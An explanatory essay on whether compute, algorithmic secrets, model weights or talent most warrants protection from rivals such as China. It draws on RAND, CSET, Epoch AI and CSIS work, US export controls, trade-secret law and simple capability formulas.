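# Algorithmic Insights, Model Weights, Compute or Talent: Which AI Asset Most Warrants Protection from Rivals

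## Four assets that go into an advanced AI system

An advanced AI system, such as the model behind a chatbot, depends on four assets that its developer may want to keep from rivals. Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, and the computing work those chips do. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together with the code to run them make up the finished model. Talent means the researchers and engineers who can build advanced AI, and their know-how. Governments and AI companies, especially in the United States, disagree about which of these assets most warrants protection. They usually have China in mind as the rival.

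Model weights are the product of training, while compute, algorithmic insights and talent are inputs. The usual picture of the inputs comes from Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper for the Georgetown research centre CSET, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. Buchanan wrote that "machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data," and he called computing power, algorithms and data the AI triad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds people, because producing the other inputs and running the training require human expertise. Data is seldom central to the dispute over protection, since developers take much of their training text from the public internet, where rivals can collect it too, and clever ways of selecting and cleaning that text count as algorithmic insights.

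### One model from recipe to user

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, disclose little about how they do it, so the process is easier to see in a smaller model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published a family of language models called Olmo 3 along with the data, code and intermediate versions. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of the models' development.

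The team first developed the recipe. It chose the network's design and assembled a training mix of about six trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), including many academic PDFs that it had converted to plain text. It wrote new software to remove duplicates at that scale and developed new methods for choosing which texts to use and which to repeat. To save compute, the researchers tested their choices on small models. Because small models often score no better than chance on hard tests, the team also had to devise an evaluation that could distinguish real differences from noise.

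The next step was pretraining, in which a network predicts each next token in a text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce its errors. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. Its pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about nine and a half days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two parallel runs, each on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, took a day and a half, and the team merged the results. The team then spent one more day training the model to handle longer texts. About nine days of post-training followed, in which the model learned from worked examples, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The whole process, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, took about 56 days.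 At $2 per chip per hour, the team puts the cost at $2.75 million.

Training produces a file of weights. Its size depends on the number of weights and on how precisely the developer stores each one. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a model with 122 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 233 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) with 16 bits per number, and at about half that in an 8-bit version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters but takes only 149 gibibytes because its numbers are stored at 4 and 8 bits. Any of these files fits on a portable drive.

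The last stage is inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. Chips load the weights into memory and compute a reply to the user's prompt. Many copies of the model can run at once, given enough chips.

### Compute for training, research and inference

A developer needs training compute in one long burst before a model exists, while demand for inference compute lasts as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but widely used services give so many answers that, as Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, most AI compute goes to inference.

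Frontier labs also use a lot of compute for research. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before the run that produces a named model, companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI, the research institute that published their article, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Like that $500 million, the $2.75 million figure for Olmo 3 excludes the work of finding the recipe.

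Epoch AI similarly used press reports to estimate the 2025 compute spending of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $4.1 billion for training and research and about $2.7 billion for inference. OpenAI has pledged about $50 billion for compute in 2026, about three times what it budgeted the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### Insights, and the people who carry them

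Developers use algorithmic insights at every stage of a model's life, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, groups them by stage. Some improve training, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Others apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its further training. Others make a finished model cheaper to run, such as quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. RAND's definition excludes compute, raw data, model weights and general public knowledge. An insight that its discoverer has not published is an algorithmic secret. In practice, the debate about protection concerns these secrets, since anyone can read published insights.

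An algorithmic insight is hard to define precisely because it can exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in a code repository, an internal document and the heads of the people who wrote it, so a thief could copy the code, take the document or get a developer to talk about it. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained aloud in a few sentences. Weights can also reveal part of the recipe, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so someone who steals the weights may also gain some of the insights.

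Talent overlaps with insights but covers more. An engineer who leaves a lab may take a particular secret, but also takes tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained from practice that nobody has fully written down, such as which experiments to try first or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names four roles as the most consequential. Research scientists come up with new techniques, and research engineers build the software for testing them quickly. Data center engineers keep thousands of chips working together, and product engineers turn models into things people use.

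### Open-weight and closed models

A developer that has finished training a model has to decide who may have its weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run or modify them on their own chips. Olmo 3 is more open than most such models. Its developers, who call it "fully open", also released the training data and code, while many others publish the weights but keep their data private. A closed model stays on servers the developer controls, and outsiders can use it only by sending questions to the developer's service and getting answers back. A rival can still train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation.

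A developer's decision whether to release its weights largely determines what it has left to protect. It cannot recall weights once it has released them, so guarding them matters only for closed models. A developer that releases its weights can still keep secret the methods it used to make them.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms and more chips can partly substitute for each other. Researchers compare them using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A lab can double its effective compute either by doubling its chips or by halving the compute its algorithms need.

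*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) formally defines the efficiency factor. Suppose an old training method A needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new method A′ needs only C/f(C) to reach the same level. Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method at that scale. With a gain of 3, the Olmo 3 team could have matched its result in under 19 days on the same chips instead of 56. The gain depends on C because a technique may help a great deal in a large training run and hardly at all in a small one.

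Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of language model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain in efficiency of nearly threefold per year. They also cite estimates that the physical compute used to train frontier models grew about fivefold per year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute.

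### Export controls, deemed exports and trade secrets

American law offers several tools for keeping these assets from rivals. One is export controls, which require a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the best-known AI case, on October 7, 2022, the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and put strict controls on the equipment and software for making advanced chips. It updated the rules a year later.

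Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a colleague on a temporary visa may therefore need a licence, just as if she had sent the code overseas. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to releases to citizens, permanent residents or certain protected individuals. It also exempts fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, so it does not cover a published algorithm.

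Trade-secret law protects a company's confidential information, whether or not the government controls its export. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. An unpublished training method can meet both conditions, and presumably the weights of a closed model can too, but weights that anyone may download cannot. The law forbids getting a secret by theft, bribery or espionage but expressly allows reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a lab has no case against a rival that works out the same technique on its own.

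Trade secret law also lets an engineer leave with the skills she has developed, but not with her employer's secrets. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, facts an employee has memorised on the job may be trade secrets, but the skills, talents and abilities developed there are not.

### Who wants to guard what

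Each asset has its advocates. Sastry and colleagues, several of them then at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, favour compute as a point of control because governments can count chips and withhold them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest to putting insights first. They describe some insights as more valuable in certain respects than any single model, but leave each lab to decide what to protect. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, concentrated on the weights, which a thief could use at once. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence ranked talent above the other elements of AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, part of its final report, calling it "the most essential requirement" because people create and manage everything else. Few of these authors would leave the other assets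 unguarded, and they disagree mostly about where to put limited money, attention and political capital.

Computing power received less attention before 2022. In the summer of 2020, Buchanan complained in his Foreign Affairs article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* that policymakers thought about data and algorithms and treated computing power as a boring commodity. Research on scaling laws that year showed that the performance of language models improves predictably with more compute. In the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls that this work and OpenAI's GPT-3 model persuaded a small group of incoming White House officials that compute was important, and they spent 2021 and 2022 getting the chip controls into place. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, weeks after the controls, and the public began to pay attention to what had been a specialists' concern.

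The controls also left Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips, so techniques that get more out of each chip became more valuable to them. American companies therefore became more likely to want to keep such techniques secret. China responded with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Beijing is also trying to bring nearly every major segment of the semiconductor supply chain inside the country. The same analysis finds that Chinese policymakers and companies as a whole focus less on a single race to human-level AI than on efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because compute and capital are scarce and partly because the government prioritizes these goals.

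## What it means for an asset to warrant protection most

People who disagree about which asset to guard are often answering different questions. Some ask which asset contributes most to progress in AI, and others ask which would help a rival most if the rival obtained it. One can also ask which assets can be protected at all, and which are least protected now. Answering one of these questions may not answer the other three.

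### Four questions with different answers

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines what contributes most to progress by comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effect of training compute from the effects of techniques shared across the field, techniques particular to one company, and quirks of single models. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. The training compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared techniques made each unit of compute only 7.5 times as effective.

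Techniques matter more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15 percent fell fiftyfold, and shared and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to that reduction. A government worried about the most capable model in the world would therefore prioritize protecting compute, while one worried about older capabilities becoming achievable with less compute would have to give techniques more weight. The calculation estimates each model's compute from its size and the amount of text it trained on, so it leaves out the experiments that preceded training.

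The asset that drove the leader's progress may not be the one a rival would gain most from obtaining. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a rival that steals a frontier model's weights can run the model immediately, with no further research. Stealing an insight doesn't give the rival a model, but the rival can apply it to one generation of models after another. For example, they say a rival that had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable.

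How much an asset warrants protection also depends on how well its owner can keep it from others. Sastry and colleagues rated this ability high for compute, medium for data, talent and trained models, and low for algorithms. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

As for which asset is least protected, Dean (2025) judged in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, that algorithmic secrets were much harder to defend than weights. He estimated that a thief would have to take about one kilobyte of data to steal a month's important secrets, compared with two terabytes for a frontier model. He assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain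 them. Dean made these estimates in April 2025. By July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most frontier developers might already have the basic security measures in place, though these would not stop a determined state.

The asset whose theft would do the most damage may not be the one that most urgently needs protection. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner rated algorithmic progress as about equal in importance to more compute. He most feared the theft of the weights of a future model able to automate AI research, because he thought it would wipe out any American lead. But he thought that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would do little for China. He argued that labs had to secure their algorithmic secrets years before their weights, because they were already working out the key techniques and thousands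 of people had access to them.

### What the rival gains, and for how long

Protecting an asset is worthwhile to the extent that it changes what a rival can do. Judging this means comparing the rival's position with the asset to the position it would have reached anyway, and to the leader's position. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to companies with little compute, and argues that copied innovations are unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. If a new technique helps both sides equally, the gap remains tenfold. Copying helps the follower more, since the leader already has the technique, but big labs also read smaller labs' research, and researchers move in both directions.

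How much a rival gains from an asset also depends on what the rival already has. A stolen training recipe is of little direct use without chips, data and engineers, although a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone better equipped. Running stolen weights requires chips, but far fewer than training them did. Chips need electricity and engineers. Even a lab that understood a competitor's technique on the day of release would have to train a new model with it. Epoch AI estimates that this would take perhaps three months, during which the competitor would be improving its own models.

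How long an advantage lasts is separate from how large it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an insight stays valuable its "shelf life", which can end when a better technique replaces the insight or when someone else discovers it independently. Suppose a leader's algorithms are ten times as efficient as a rival's. If the rival improves its own threefold a year, it will reach the leader's present level in about two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. The rival would need nearly six years at the slowest of these rates and one year at the fastest. Even a perfectly guarded secret would thus preserve the lead for only a limited time, and for less if others publish the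 same idea.

The same is true of other controls. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, examines how to keep dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy actors. It notes that once someone has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Export controls raise the cost of acquiring the capability, but the falling costs gradually cancel this out, so in Sytsma's model the controls delay acquisition for a limited time. The value of the delay depends on how the protector uses it, and Sytsma would use it to build defences against the harms themselves.

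### Why a chip differs from an idea or a file

Whether anyone can withhold an asset depends partly on whether it is an object or an idea. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the Nobel laureate's work on economic growth, explains the distinction with a treatment for the dehydration that kills children with diarrhoea. The treatment is sugar, salt and a few cheap minerals dissolved in water in the right proportions. The ingredients in one cup can treat only one child, but any number of parents can use the recipe at the same time without using it up. Economists call the ingredients rival goods and the recipe a nonrival good, where "rival" refers to users competing for the same thing, not to rival countries.

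A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and while one company is using all of them, nobody else can. An algorithmic insight or a file of weights can be copied, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. Duplicating weights is free, but running the copy takes chips, so the service still costs money to provide. Jones classes human capital with objects rather than ideas, which groups talent with chips. An engineer can work a given hour for only one employer, although she can share her ideas with several.

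The distinction matters because a partial failure of protection does less damage for compute than for information that can be copied. Export controls that stop nine out of ten chips leave the rival with a tenth of the chips it wanted, but a rival that fails in nine out of ten attempts to steal a training method still gets the whole method. An owner also notices when its chips are gone, and can throw out intruders it finds using its computers. An owner whose information is copied still has everything it had before, may never learn of the theft, and cannot take the copy back.

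Ideas are easy to share, but their owners can keep them secret or use patents to restrict the use of ideas that anyone can read. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives the example of quantitative trading firms, whose staff could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. Some of these firms have still kept their methods secret for years. He thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor closely.

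### What protection costs the protector

Guarding secrets makes a lab's research harder. At the highest of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, work on the most sensitive insights happens only in hardened facilities with no connection to outside networks. Researchers cannot work remotely, face limits on travel and may live on site. No one may have access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Protecting weights disrupts research less, because they can be kept on a few central servers while most staff work as usual. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against the most capable states and very burdensome, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden for a given organisation.

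Aschenbrenner was willing to accept a 10 percent slowdown of American research in exchange for security. The effect is modest but accumulates. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a lab at full speed will be nine times as efficient after two years, and a lab at 90 percent speed about 7.2 times, a fifth less. He considers the slowdown clearly better than having everything stolen at once. That comparison favours his position because it assumes that security measures succeed completely and that without them everything is stolen. A lab that slows down by 10 percent and still loses half its secrets does less well, and nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be.

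Withholding chips from rivals reduces sales for the companies that would have supplied them. Aschenbrenner estimated the loss to American investors at hundreds of billions of dollars, in exchange for perhaps tripling what Chinese labs pay for compute. Holding on to talent can restrict people's freedom. A government can deny a visa or subsidise research, but as Sastry and colleagues note, privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far it can control where people work and whom they talk to.

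### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on the way compute and algorithms combine. Let T be a developer's training compute and A the efficiency of its algorithms, both in arbitrary units. Suppose the leader has T = 100 and A = 50, while the rival has T = 10 and A = 5. The tenfold gap in compute is realistic for some companies, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The tenfold gap in algorithms is an assumption.

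Cunningham and colleagues give two formulas for capability, C. The conventional one is C = A × T, which is the effective compute of the previous section. The other is C = T × min(A, T), where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. They offer it as an extreme case, prompted by evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. Under this second formula, better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Beyond that point, a developer needs more compute to benefit from them.

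| What the rival obtains | C = A × T | C = T × min(A, T) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| The leader's algorithms (A = 50) | 500 | 100 |
| Ten times the chips (T = 100) | 500 | 500 |
| Both | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With the conventional formula, the stolen algorithms and the chips each raise the rival from 50 to 500. With the capped formula, the chips still raise it to 500, but the stolen algorithms raise it only to 100. The rival can use them only up to A = 10, the level of its compute, and the rest of the improvement has no effect until it gets more chips.

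Under the capped formula, the value of a theft also depends on whether it happens before or after the rival gets the extra chips. A rival that already has them gains tenfold, going from 500 to 5,000, while a rival without them gains only twofold. Effective chip controls would therefore make stolen secrets less valuable, and if those controls failed, guarding the secrets would become more important. Under the conventional formula, the theft is worth a factor of ten either way.

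Even with the cap, chips are not always the asset to guard. A rival with half the leader's compute (T = 50) and the same weak algorithms (A = 5) has a capability of 250 under both formulas. Matching the leader's chips would raise it to 500, while stealing the leader's algorithms would raise it to 2,500. Under either formula, then, algorithms are the asset to withhold from a rival that has nearly enough chips. Compute is the asset to withhold if the rival is short of chips and the cap is real.

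A model with a capability of 500 is not ten times as clever as one with a capability of 50. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute raised the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by a factor of about 2.2, enough to take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Researchers cannot observe A directly, so they usually calculate it by dividing capability by compute. A therefore includes everything other than chips, such as better data and good engineering. A thief who copies a document gets only part of A, so the figure of 500 for the theft is an upper limit.

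### Stolen weights and hired staff

If the rival steals the leader's weights, it immediately has a model with a capability of 5,000, which is a hundred times its own and ten times the most it could reach with the stolen algorithms. But if its chips for running models are as scarce as its chips for training them, it can run only a tenth as many copies as the leader. Its ability to train models also hardly changes, because A and T are still 5 and 10, apart from whatever its engineers can learn about the recipe by studying the file. When the leader releases its next model, the rival must steal again or fall behind.

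The stolen algorithms are worth less at first but more later. Suppose the rival's compute stays fixed at 10 and its algorithms improve threefold a year. Under the conventional formula, the rival would need about two years to build its own model with a capability of 5,000 if it started from the stolen algorithms, and a little over four if it started from its own. Under the capped formula it could never build such a model, because its capability cannot exceed 100 without more chips. Of the things the rival could steal in this example, only the weights get around its shortage of training compute.

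Models may also be starting to help develop their successors. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which more capable AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms, which in turn makes AI more capable. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure the authors consider very likely too high. A thief could use a stolen model in the same way, but this work also takes a growing number of chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Because the rival could run fewer copies, its research would be slower too.

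Hiring the leader's staff changes the rate at which A grows. In the simplest model Cunningham and colleagues use, the yearly improvement in algorithms depends on the amount of research labour and on how good the algorithms already are. Suppose the new staff raise the rival's yearly improvement from 50 percent to 100 percent. After three years, A is 40 instead of about 17. Under the conventional formula, the rival's capability is then 400 instead of about 170. Under the capped formula, it is 100 in both cases, and the new staff have only brought the rival to its limit sooner.

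The calculation leaves out some effects of people changing jobs. A researcher who brings a secret with her gives the rival part of the immediate jump as well as the faster growth. The leader also loses her work, whereas it would still have a file that someone copied. If the rival cannot supply the compute she needs for experiments, she will achieve less there than she did before.

### The weakest-link view

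Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) instead holds that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input." Data centres cannot run without energy, models cannot learn without data, and nobody can build anything without talent. As a formula, capability would equal the smallest of the inputs rather than their product.

In the example, if the two scales are comparable, the rival's capability would be the smaller of 5 and 10. Ten times the chips would not raise it, because the rival's algorithms are the limit. Stealing the leader's algorithms would double its capability from 5 to 10, where chips would become the limit. This reverses the result of the capped formula, in which the rival gained more from chips, even though both formulas describe bottlenecks.

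On the weakest-link view, a country holds a rival back by withholding whatever the rival is shortest of, and helps itself by building up whatever it lacks. ARI believes that China may have the advantage in energy, data and talent, and the United States in compute. On that assessment, Washington should withhold compute and build up the other three. ARI itself emphasizes building, and wants the United States to lead in every input.

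Taken literally, the view leaves no room for substitution, but Mertens and colleagues found that more compute goes with better scores even among models with comparable techniques. That could not happen if techniques were always the limit. The conventional formula makes substitution too easy, since it implies that a developer with a single chip could match anyone, given good enough algorithms. The capped formula avoids this but puts the limit at exactly A = T, which comes from the arbitrary units and not from any measurement. It may also treat the limit as fixed when it is partly a result of incentives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found techniques suited to large training runs because they were planning large training runs. A developer that expected to stay short of chips might look for different techniques and find some that the leader had no reason to seek.

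All three formulas omit the leader's response and the time it takes to put an asset to use. The true degree of substitution probably lies between the extremes, but there is little evidence on where. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well researchers and experimental compute replace each other was inconclusive. They propose that labs randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

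## The case for guarding compute

People who would guard compute first argue that nobody can build and run frontier AI without a great many advanced chips, and that chips are easier to keep from a rival than any other AI input. Their argument does not require knowing exactly how far better algorithms can replace chips. Sastry and colleagues gave it its standard form in February 2024, more than a year after the United States began withholding advanced chips from China. Their paper covers AI governance in general, including safety rules and wider access to computing power, and does not prescribe particular policies.

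### The premises

Frontier models need an enormous and growing amount of compute. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which is about a 40- to 90-fold increase over 13 years. Most of the remaining growth came from developers using far more chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030.

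Sastry and colleagues looked only at deep learning, which uses more compute than some other AI techniques, and they admit that this biases their analysis towards the importance of compute. They also note that some specialised systems achieve impressive results with much less compute.

Developers also need chips for experiments before the training run and for serving users after it. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that a lead in compute can be self-reinforcing, because a country with more chips can run more of the experiments that produce better algorithms. One copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model because it was short of compute, as Shen reported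 in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026).

Very few firms can make these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data centre GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

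Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms control it that a government with authority over them can deny access to it. The United States has direct authority over Nvidia. It reaches foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a licence for certain chips they make with American technology. It needs allies' cooperation for the rest.

A large stock of chips is also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues worked out the power demand of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. A server with eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would need nearly 130 megawatts. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, while nobody has a comparable measure of an engineer's skill. The paper rates five assets on four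 properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Its owner can exclude others | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Others can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers provide it | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, and the high score for detection needs some qualification. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what it is computing, and most large data centres do ordinary work. A determined state could also build underground. Sastry and colleagues add that controls on compute could fail because better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and because the controls give a rival reasons to smuggle chips and develop its own supply.

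The argument still has supporters in Washington's think tanks. Egan's report calls compute one of the government's best levers because it is physical and has a narrow supply chain, while know-how can spread through a conversation at a party. Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, gave feedback on the report. Harithas would measure the technological competition between the United States and China mainly by compute. Neither Egan nor Harithas thinks controls are enough. Egan wants Washington to supply chips to friendly countries as well as deny them to China, and Harithas wants more chipmaking at home.

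### How large the American lead is

Harithas projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, meaning chips suited to AI work, and China 4.6 million, about a quarter of the two countries' total. He based this on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis on shipments and installed chips. Most of the American chips belong to AI labs and the largest cloud companies. The Chinese total includes 790,000 of Nvidia's A800 and H800, versions of its chips modified for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million of the later H20 and B20. The remaining 1.9 million are Huawei's Ascend chips, the same number as his estimate of Chinese output for 2024 and 2025 combined.

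The count gives a Huawei chip the same weight as a much faster American one, so it understates the gap in computing power. If the average chip in China did half as much work as the average chip in the United States, a lead of three to one would become six to one. But leaving out smuggled chips, which Harithas could not quantify, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad makes the gap look larger. The count also assumes that Nvidia's projected deliveries went ahead while the controls kept changing. Both countries have added chips since.

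National totals may matter less than how many chips one developer can bring together. CSIS put the largest American training cluster of the time, xAI's in Memphis, at about 100,000 chips, or 2 percent of the projected Chinese stock. A cluster of 500,000 would take 11 percent, and one of two million would take over 40 percent. Harithas concludes that China could match the largest American training runs for some years by concentrating its chips in one place, but not once a single model takes millions of chips. His case for the controls therefore depends on training runs continuing to grow, because China's smaller stock may be enough if they stop.

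### American controls since October 2022

The October 2022 U.S. export controls aimed to strangle China's AI and supercomputing industries by cutting off their high-end chips, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Washington had often targeted only the Chinese military, but that would not work because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the military access to the best commercial AI.

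The first version of the US export controls on chips had gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the rule relied too heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. Manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust afterwards. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The government tightened the rules on October 17, 2023, and the experts quoted by CNAS (2023) expected the controls to keep changing. In December 2024, the government added 140 companies and other organisations to a list of restricted buyers because they might divert chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

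In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped how much compute most of them could import. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of it.

The Trump administration also loosened the controls on China itself. It let Nvidia sell the H200, which is one generation older than its Blackwell chips, with approval case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that this gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies, but little lasting trade followed. By December 2026, according to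 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Less advanced chips had still earned it $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

The newest rule deals with chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 19, 2026 for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going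 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Olmo 3 team did most of its pretraining on 1,024 H100s. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

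Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As Faisal summarises them, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved to add them in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global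 supply chains*).

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling could undermine a government's ability to withhold chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

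Supporters of the controls can reply that a leaky embargo still keeps most chips out, but this limits China's total stock more than it limits a single laboratory. A hundred thousand chips are 0.7 percent of the projected American stock, so a leak too small to affect the national balance could equip one cluster of the size Harithas considered the largest of its time. If clusters grow to a million chips, smugglers would have to divert ten times as many and bring them together in one place with enough power to run them.

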